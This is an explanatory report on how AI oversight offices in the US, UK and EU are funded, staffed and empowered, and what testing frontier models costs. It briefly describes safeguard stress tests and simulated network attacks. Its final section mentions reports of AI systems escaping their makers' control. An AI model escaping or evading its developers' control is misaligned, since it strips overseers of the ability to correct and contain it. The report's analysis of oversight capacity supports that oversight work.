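# AI oversight offices without the money, staff or expertise to do their work: the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

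## When does an AI oversight office exist only on paper?

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a public body to test or supervise the most capable AI models. Officials there try to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The bodies differ widely in money, staff and legal power, and some cannot do much of the work their governments have given them.

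In November 2026 American companies led the field in AI. The US Commerce Department's testing centre had $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still published guidance on how to test models, but this did not include results for particular models. On 24 November it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on measuring how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

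The US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The "SI" comes from an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

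### Offices, models and tests

All three are oversight offices, meaning public bodies whose job is to test AI systems, monitor them or enforce rules on them, whether or not they can compel companies to cooperate. A hollow office is one that formally exists but lacks the means to do a substantial part of its assigned work.

These offices are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that fit this definition change as the technology advances, so an office's workload can grow while its mandate stays the same. Testers may be familiar with last year's frontier model by now, but they have to start again on its successor.

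An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may give a model a long set of exam questions, let it act on a practice computer network, or try to talk it into answering requests it should refuse. Interpreting the results takes expertise. NIST observes that people often claim a model has a broad ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when the test measured only how accurately it answered a set of maths problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

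Model access means what a developer lets an evaluator use. The shallowest access is to the public product, which any subscriber can use. Deeper access covers unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, and internal records. Depth matters because a tester who sees the public version refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen learns something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could explain it without them.

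### Two senses of "unfunded mandate"

City and state governments popularized the term "unfunded mandate" in the 1970s and 1980s, when they lobbied against federal requirements that came without federal money. Congress eventually responded with the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, strictly defines an unfunded mandate as a provision that would either impose an "enforceable duty" on a state, local or tribal government or the private sector, or cut the authorized federal aid for complying with an earlier mandate.

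The Act allows such provisions but makes them more visible and somewhat harder to pass. The Congressional Budget Office must report whether a bill's direct costs to other governments would reach $50 million in any of the first five years, a threshold that had risen with inflation to $99 million by 2023. The threshold for the private sector is twice as high. A mandate counts as unfunded if the federal government does not cover its full estimated cost. If an unfunded mandate falls on other governments, a member can raise a point of order that may stop the chamber from considering the bill. The Act has large exemptions, including national security and most conditions attached to federal grants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that agencies' rules seldom triggered the Act.

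Hardly any AI oversight office has an unfunded mandate in the sense of the US Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. Congress or the president can assign work to a federal testing centre without funding it, but the Act does not cover this because the centre is neither another government nor a private company. Nor does it cover a state legislature that gives AI enforcement to its own attorney general. The EU's arrangement is closer to an unfunded mandate of this kind, since the EU AI Act requires member states to designate national authorities and provide resources for them, although the US statute does not apply there.

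The looser sense of "unfunded mandate" is more useful for AI oversight. The Congressional Research Service (2004) described unfunded mandates generally as requirements that a unit of government imposes without providing funds for the costs of compliance. If the duty can fall on a body at any level of government, the term covers every case of interest here, in which a body is given a duty but not the money to perform it.

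### Authorization and appropriation

An American office can exist only on paper because Congress ordinarily decides policy and funding separately. An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It often sets a ceiling on spending, but it "does not provide funding for government activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. The money comes from a separate law, called an appropriation.

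The Office of Technology Assessment is the classic case of an office that exists in law but has no funding. Congress created it in 1972 to advise members on science and technology and ended its funding in 1995, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Technology Assessment in Congress*. The law that created it stayed in place. Ten years later, the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2005) still included the founding section, along with a note giving the Architect of the Capitol control of the office's library, computers and photocopiers. Members proposed restoring the funding in 2003 and 2004. The question was still open in 2020, when the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) again reviewed the options.

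A programme can also receive money without a law that explicitly authorizes its funding. *Budget Process*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee, reproduces a Congressional Budget Office passage saying that some Treasury programmes are funded every year though they have never had an explicit authorization of appropriations. The US centre was in a similar position in mid-2026, with a budget but no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorize funding for it. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the centre would still need an appropriation before it could hire anyone.

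### Six things an office needs

An oversight office needs a task, money, skilled staff, access to models, authority to act on its findings, and freedom to report them, and it may lack any of these. Outsiders rarely see inside these offices, so it helps to know what each gap looks like from outside.

A task has to be specific enough for someone to check whether the office did it. The US centre's task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mostly meets this standard. Officials are to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. An office with no real task has a founding document full of words like "support" and "engage", and nobody can name anything it must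 produce or a deadline. The problem is harder to spot when a list mixes testing with other duties. The same list makes the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in government and has it guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and staff could work hard on those duties all year while testing very little.

A lack of money shows in budget documents when lawmakers authorize funds but don't appropriate them, or when funding stays flat while the office's duties grow. Over time it also shows in the work, as when an office borrows staff from other agencies or tests one model in a period when companies released several. Companies sometimes point out the shortage themselves. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, ABC News reported.

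Vacancies, departures and acting heads are the visible signs that an office lacks skilled staff. The US centre's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Such signs give only a rough idea of the damage, because outsiders can count the people who left but mostly cannot tell whether the new hires know how to do the same work. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, lost nearly a third of its workforce after President Trump took office, and its acting director later planned to hire 300 people. Members of Congress who asked for an investigation complained that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026).

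An office without access to developers' models tests them only after release, or limits itself to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The US centre has relied on developers' consent for access. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Yet two of the assessments it published that year covered Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it could test without anyone's permission. The agreements may have led to other tests that stayed confidential, but the public could not judge the agreements' value from those two assessments.

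An office without authority can discuss its findings with a developer, but the developer decides what to do about them. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, whose staff crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. The US centre's task list includes voluntary agreements and voluntary standards, but no power to make a company do anything. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

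Of the requirements, freedom to report is the one whose loss is hardest to interpret from outside. Typically, an office stops publishing without explanation, or publishes general guidance instead of results. Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre's model reports had stopped. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House might mute findings, but so far this is only a worry. There are at least two possible explanations for the missing reports. Staff may be testing as before but unable to publish, or they may be testing less. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they do not know what remedy to ask for.

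### A test for hollowness

New offices, like those that exist only on paper, have unfilled posts and few publications. The difference is that new offices are due to get the money, staff, expertise and powers they need. A press release about future ambitions is poor evidence of this, and an enacted budget or a start date for a legal power is much better.

An office may also be small by design. If a government wants a team of twenty to write testing guidance, and the team writes it, the office is not hollow, even if the country's oversight as a whole is inadequate. Hollowness is the gap between an office's tasks and its means, and whether the tasks were ambitious enough is a separate question. Awkwardly, this means a government can avoid the charge of running a hollow office by giving it less to do.

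A captured office serves the interests of the companies it oversees, though it may have plenty of money and staff. Signs of capture in its work include testing what companies are happy to have tested and softening conclusions after they complain. Close contact with industry is weak evidence of capture, particularly where the government openly assigned the office that role, as it did with the US centre. OpenAI's request for a better-funded centre is also ambiguous, since a company might want either a competent tester or a friendly one.

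Political overruling happens when an office delivers a finding and a minister or president decides otherwise. Elected leaders are entitled to do that, and one rejected finding leaves the office as capable as before. But a standing order to keep all findings inside the government removes one of the six requirements. If informing the public was among the office's tasks, that part of the office now exists only on paper.

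A reader can sort out most cases in four steps:

1. Take the office's task list from its statute or official website, and drop any item that has no checkable product.
2. For each remaining task, look for a product from the past twelve months, such as a test report, an inspection or a fine.
3. Where there is none, ask which of the six requirements is missing and whether its absence would explain the gap.
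4. Look for a binding commitment to supply what is missing, such as an enacted appropriation, open recruitment for named posts or a date on which a power takes effect.

If an office lacks a substantial part of the list at the third step and the fourth step finds no binding commitment, the office is hollow. A binding commitment suggests that the office is new rather than hollow, and a full budget year seems a reasonable time to wait before checking again. If all six requirements are present but the work is still missing or unusually lenient, capture or political interference is the more likely explanation. The second step is the weakest because confidential work leaves no public product, so the answer for an office with security duties should stay provisional unless legislators or auditors have examined it from the inside.

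After 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment existed only on paper, because it had tasks in law but no money for any of them and no commitment that the money would come. Today's AI offices are harder to classify, partly because their tasks require different amounts of legal power. An institute that only has to study models can rely on voluntary access for as long as companies grant it, but an office that has to enforce a law needs the legal power to require it.

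| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK institute (AISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Legal basis | Executive action; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | Government decision; part of the science and technology ministry, no statute of its own | European Commission decision; powers under the AI Act |
| Power to compel companies | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements | Yes, since August 2026: can demand information and model access, and impose fines |

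## What does it cost to test frontier models?

Whether an office can do its work on $10 million a year depends on what its tasks cost. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the US centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version of that work. Most of that money would go on staff, because skilled people do most of the work in an evaluation. Long tests of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, may change this.

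### From access to report

To test an unreleased model, officials first have to agree with its developer on which version they get and what they may do with it. This takes lawyers and technical staff but almost no computing power. One agreement may not be enough, because models change before release. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the UK institute two versions of its Mythos Preview model, and that the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. An office that tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

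Testers also need tests to run. One of those two simulated attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a company's protected database. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An office needs software engineers and people who know how real attackers work to build a test like this. The Institute for Progress expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers for other work. That looks optimistic, because a model had completed both of the UK institute's simulations by June 2026. When the best models can finish a test, it no longer shows which of them is stronger, and someone has to build a harder one.

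Testers then try to get the model's best performance. They write a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and keep track of its work. They also set a limit on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model may use. A low limit can make a strong model look weak. When the UK institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from about two hours of human work to about 14.

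The effect of raising the token limit varies a lot between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK institute, ran six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, an even larger increase added 0.3 points. Testers seldom know in advance how much a higher limit will help, so they have to pay for the long runs to find out. They need computing power for this step, and staff with enough experience to choose good set-ups.

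Reading the transcripts is slow and requires skilled staff. They may go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. Scores alone can be badly misleading. In the original design of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

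Testers also repeat runs, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The same article describes a benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when testers required consistent success over eight runs. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times under each of two conditions. Repeats multiply the computing bill but add little work for staff beyond the extra transcripts.

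Some tests also need people with security clearance. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, testers have to know where real attempts fail, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The Institute for Progress expects the US centre to develop these tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which employ the specialists. Work with classified material also needs secure computers, which the US government is short of. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (America First Policy Institute, March 2026), Yusuf Mahmood blames this shortage for delaying or stopping AI adoption in federal agencies.

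Finally, staff write up the results for officials, who may want a plain answer on whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators increasingly think they should not give a single score. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, notes that a score at one level of spending becomes less useful when performance keeps rising with more spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets. People who understand both the test and the policy question then have to explain to a minister or a congressional committee what those results mean.

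### How the $84 million adds up

The Institute for Progress estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. It takes that ratio from NIST's budget.

It then prices four workstreams, drawn mainly from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025:

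- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, shape international standards and work with industry

These come to $52 million, enough for about 148 people. The institute adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, then 10% for overhead. To that base it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million, a little short of the institute's "up to $84M". Computing accounts for only $5 million to $6 million of it.

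For $26 million, the centre could run basic tests for the most serious risks on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would have to drop many secondary tasks and could do little work with industry or foreign partners.

The table compares both estimates with four amounts that the centre has had or might get. The last column shows how many people each amount would pay for if the centre spent it on nothing else. The $20 million figure for the House bill comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

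| Annual funding | Share of $84m | Share of $26m | People at $351,360 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m: appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 12% | 38% | 28 |
| $15m: the appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | 18% | 58% | 43 |
| $20m: ceiling in the House bill of June 2026 | 24% | 77% | 57 |
| $27m: president's request for fiscal 2027 | 32% | 104% | 77 |

The centre would also have to pay for overhead, contracts and computing. If it divided its budget in the institute's proportions, $10 million would cover about 22 people, including support staff. Only the president's request would pay for the minimal version. The White House prepared that request before the release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models whose hacking abilities prompted the institute's estimate.

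### How far to trust the estimate

The institute wants Congress to give the centre more money, so it has a reason to estimate high. It consulted members of leading evaluation organisations, who may share that interest, and compared its numbers with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. The $84 million also covers much besides testing. Building and running evaluations accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million in workstreams. If other costs are divided in the same proportion, an office that only tested models would need about $62 million, and the $10 million appropriation would cover 16% of that. The Action Plan also recommends these tasks but doesn't legally require them, and a government that dropped some would need less money.

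The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a higher estimate of $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The federation is also arguing for a bigger centre, but its plan includes dedicated high-security computing facilities, which would be hard to build with the roughly $5 million a year that the Institute for Progress allows for all computing. If the US centre is to run its own classified tests rather than borrow other agencies' facilities, $84 million is probably too low, at least in the first years.

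That allowance buys more unclassified testing than one might expect. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 in fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, skipped one test of one model because of an expected cost of about $20,000. The whole comparison, which covered nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face. With eight repeats it would cost about $320,000, slightly less than one employee for a year on the Institute for Progress's figures.

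The UK institute's costs for hacking tests are also modest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 short hacking tasks in the institute's collection would cost about $3,600 per model. Hugging Face's article argues that safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. For ordinary benchmarks, this seems more likely to be true of a university group than of a government office with tens of millions of dollars.

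Longer tasks could cost much more to test. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. If $60 buys 50 million tokens, an attempt that uses a billion costs about $1,200. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would then cost $600,000 per model, and testing ten models a year would use up the entire computing allowance. Tasks that need several billion tokens, or testers who try several scaffolds, would push the total well above the allowance. The 8% share therefore looks reasonable for the tests that evaluators mostly ran up to early 2026, but too small for an office that wants to test agents on tasks that would take a person a week.

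Falling prices may not make testing cheaper overall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of a given level of performance fell, with some runs of SWE-bench Verified costing thousands of dollars. The *EarlyEval* method predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This saves money and largely preserves the ranking of agents, but safety testers also care about rare successes late in a run. Agents solved about 8% of the UK institute's hacking tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and stopping unpromising runs early might miss some of these successes.

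Good cost data are also scarce. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what its tests cost, METR said that for its headline results it seeks a model's best possible performance regardless of cost, so its spending does not easily show the price of a given ability. METR argues that a proper measure should count every expense, including any experiments the agent runs, not just the fees for using the model.

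### The price of skilled people

Salaries could change the total more than ordinary computing costs could. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which it admits is too much for administrators and too little for senior technical staff. It says the centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders above the normal cap to compete with companies, using special hiring powers that NIST already has. It gives no figure for what companies pay, and a fair comparison would have to include company shares, whose value can change quickly. Doubling the salaries of the 148 people in the four workstreams would add about $29 million a year, or about five times the whole computing allowance, even if benefits and overhead stayed the same.

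Higher salaries would leave other obstacles in place. Mahmood also blames slow hiring and divestment rules, which can require officials to sell investments that conflict with their work. Someone with a large stake in an AI company might give up more by selling the shares than by taking the lower salary. Some people still accept these terms. In mid-2026 the US centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer reported that many people considered the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. A small office can evidently hire a few such people below market rates, but hiring 148 of them that way would be much harder.

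### "One-eighth" or "almost six times"

Two published comparisons of the US and British budgets seem to disagree. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times the US centre's funding. A few months later, in November 2026, ABC News put it at about eight times.

The ratios differ because the two outlets counted the American budget differently. ABC News counted only the $10 million appropriation, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million, which implies a British budget of slightly less than $90 million. A British budget of about $85 million fits both ratios, since it is 8.5 times the smaller American figure and 5.7 times the larger. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September 2026, so each ratio was reasonable when it appeared,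 but one-eighth is the better figure for late 2026.

The gap between the British and US budgets may soon widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money were spread over three years, for example, the British budget would be nearly 14 times the US appropriation.

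The Institute for Progress calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its total government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, the centre would get $850 million a year. This is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a given model costs about the same in both countries, regardless of the size of their budgets.

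## What happened to the US federal testing centre?

Congress gave the US centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is far below the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks the centre's full list of tasks would cost. The centre still tested models and published results until the middle of 2026. Between April and July that year, it lost two directors, and administration officials told it to stop publishing its model reports.

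The table lists the main events and shows which of the six requirements each one affected.

| Date | Event | Requirement affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Biden administration founds the centre, and leading companies agree to share details of their models | Task and model access gained |
| Fiscal 2024 | Congress provides $10 million, then repeats the sum for two years | Money gained, then flat |
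| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames the centre | Task changed |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan recommends more work for it | Task enlarged without money |
| Fiscal 2025–26 | A federal technology fund lends it $10 million | Money, for two years |
| April 2026 | The president requests $27 million for fiscal 2027 | Money proposed |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's job within days and Chris Fall replaces him | Skilled staff |
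| May 2026 | The Commerce Department takes details of testing agreements off its website | Freedom to report reduced |
| 2 June 2026 | An executive order gives classified cyber testing to other agencies | Task and authority |
| June 2026 | Officials stop the centre's model reports | Freedom to report lost |
| 25 June 2026 | A House committee approves a bill authorizing $20 million a year | Money proposed |
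| 20 July 2026 | Fall resigns | Skilled staff |
| Autumn 2026 | The centre gets its third name, and officials ask its staff to report informally to a White House office | Freedom to report at risk |
| November 2026 | Senators release a 2027 spending bill while a stopgap funds the government | Money undecided |

### From safety institute to standards centre

The leading AI companies' cooperation with the centre was voluntary from the beginning and was still voluntary in late 2026. ABC News reports that under President Biden the companies agreed to share details of their models with the centre and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

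The centre's renaming in June 2025 moved the emphasis from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The testers' work seems to have changed little. Two people familiar with it told Transformer in mid-2026 that the centre was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden. These anonymous sources may be biased in the centre's favour, but its publications support their account. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites both evaluations and credits the centre with finding significant security vulnerabilities that businesses needed to know about before choosing a model.

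The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended much more work for the centre but did not fund it. A year later none of the centre's responsibilities was in statute. Transformer lists them as including managing the voluntary testing agreements, evaluating foreign models and, "theoretically", coordinating other federal agencies on AI risks. The coordinating role is the weakest of these, because a small office without a statute can invite the intelligence agencies or the Department of Energy to a meeting, but they don't have to come or take its advice.

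### The money up to spring 2026

The fiscal 2026 budget agreement in Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement at NIST, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million and still kept to the agreement.

The total budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, rose by $690 million that year to $1.85 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the president's science budget. One-time projects chosen by members of Congress accounted for $663 million of the new total, 66 times the centre's appropriation. A general shortage of money at NIST therefore cannot explain why the centre's budget stayed flat.

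The centre's two-year loan of $10 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. A loan is a poor basis for permanent posts, and the fund's own finances were also insecure. MeriTalk reports that the fund's authority lapsed for the first time since its creation in 2017, which froze nearly $200 million for federal technology projects, and that Congress then gave it $5 million, half of what the centre alone had borrowed.

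In April 2026 the president asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities and any threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Two months later, administration officials stopped the centre from publishing its evaluations.

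The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST. The increase works out at about $470,000 per post. At the Institute for Progress's cost per employee, the posts would leave about $4 million of it for computing, contracts and other costs. If all 34 posts went to the centre, they would more than double the number of staff its appropriation pays for, which is fewer than 30. But some might be elsewhere in NIST, because the request assigns them to a wider programme on emerging technologies.

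This increase is part of a request that would cut NIST's budget by 53.8%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. That percentage overstates the damage to NIST's regular work, because two-thirds of the cut comes from the end of the one-time projects, which nobody expected to continue. Without those projects in the 2026 total, the cut is about 28%. More than half of that smaller cut comes from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers modernize.

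The administration's budget request included $17 million more for AI at NIST, but $28 million less for quantum science and $19 million less for biotechnology, whose budget would fall by a third to $38 million. The centre has to assess whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, so it may want help from the biotechnology scientists whose work the request would reduce. On balance, the request was still good for the centre, because it was one of the few parts of NIST that the administration wanted to enlarge.

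### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as the centre's director in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic.

Mitchell (2026) reported the Commerce Department's milder version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal. In this version, the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Burns was gone within days in both versions, but they differ on whether he had really started and who made the decision. Unlike the Post's account, the department's doesn't explain why it changed its mind so late.

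Burns's connection with a company that the White House disliked is a more likely explanation than concern about conflicts of interest. It is reasonable to be wary of a director who used to work for a company whose models the centre tests, but the administration does not seem to have applied this as a general rule. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July.

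Fall had managed federal research before, as head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after three months in the post, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The June executive order, the order to stop publishing and the argument over Anthropic's Mythos model all came during those three months.

A department spokesperson told Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026) that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would "continue to oversee" the centre and also serve as its acting director. The Senate had confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, as head of NIST on 18 May, so he took on the centre after only two months of running a much larger agency, for which the president had just proposed deep cuts. He was still doing both jobs in November.

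An acting director can keep a competent technical team working, but has a harder time recruiting senior people or arguing for the centre against bigger agencies when everyone expects a successor. According to Transformer, the centre's technical staff still had a strong reputation in July, though the UK institute had more than three times as many people. By November ABC News was reporting departures, but it did not say how many people had left or what their roles were. The team may have weakened over those months, but the evidence is too limited to say by how much.

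Two days after Fall's resignation, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee that he wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a spell in government before they return to other work. This is a sensible way to staff a small testing office, because it brings in people with recent knowledge of how companies build models. But many of those people work at Anthropic or its rivals, so they have other options, and what happened to Burns gives them a reason to hesitate that more money would not remove.

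### The order to stop publishing

The first restriction on what the public could see came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, Transformer reports. The agreements may have continued. But the centre's access depended on such agreements, and outsiders lost one of the few ways to check what each company had promised.

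On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

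A week later, news broke that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. The halt was to last until the government had implemented the June order, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) by The Standing, a website that tracks government actions. The Standing also says that the centre had published more than 40 evaluations by then. That number may include evaluations the centre never made public, so it is safer to treat it as a rough measure of how much the centre tested than of how much it published.

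The officials had some reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker choose a model or a method. The NSA also has expertise and secure facilities that the centre lacks, so it is a reasonable place for the most sensitive cyber tests. But neither reason required the centre to stop reporting publicly. Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations, and these could continue alongside classified ones. The case for secrecy is particularly weak for models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test.

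Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should help secure the country's infrastructure, and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American models. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He mainly argued that open findings help other researchers and companies test models themselves. He also pointed out that the centre had published comparisons of leading Chinese models with American ones, an argument likely to appeal to an administration that wants to beat China.

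The letter did not end the halt, which was still in force in early November, five months after it began. Officials had described the halt as temporary but tied it to implementing an order whose main product is classified, so outsiders have no obvious way to tell when that condition has been met.

The centre could still produce tools for other testers. In October 2026 it worked on a chemistry benchmark with Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Such work has lasting value because other evaluators can use a good benchmark even if the centre does not publish its own scores. But it is a poor substitute for a government report on a named model, because a business choosing between two models, or a member of Congress asking whether one of them is dangerous, needs test results for those models.

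### New instruments without known budgets

While the centre had no permanent head, the administration created several other ways of dealing with advanced AI. Little public information is available about their resources.

| Instrument | Who does the work | Known money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The agencies' own staff; an order cannot appropriate money |
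| Voluntary testing framework, finalized in August 2026 | Unclear without the text | No public figure |
| Voluntary safety pact, September 2026 | The companies | No public figure; no monitoring plan by early November |
| Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026 | A new body set up by the president | No public figure |

The June order has the strongest resources behind it because it relies on existing agencies. The NSA has far more money and technical staff than the centre has ever had. CISA is in a worse position because its workforce is depleted. Unless Congress adds money, the three agencies have to pay for the new tests by doing less of something else. The order also covers less than the centre does. The benchmarking process Budd describes concerns cyber capabilities, so it does not replace the centre's work on biological and chemical weapons.

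The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released the text by 10 September, CBS News reported. In July, Transformer wrote that the centre would reportedly play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards for models. If so, the framework may have given the centre a clearer role than it had in the spring. But without the text, neither the public nor the members of Congress who decide how many testers to fund can check the centre's work against it.

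The September pact came after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Self-policing costs the government almost nothing, but somebody still has to check whether the companies keep their promises. The centre is an obvious candidate, since it already tests their models.

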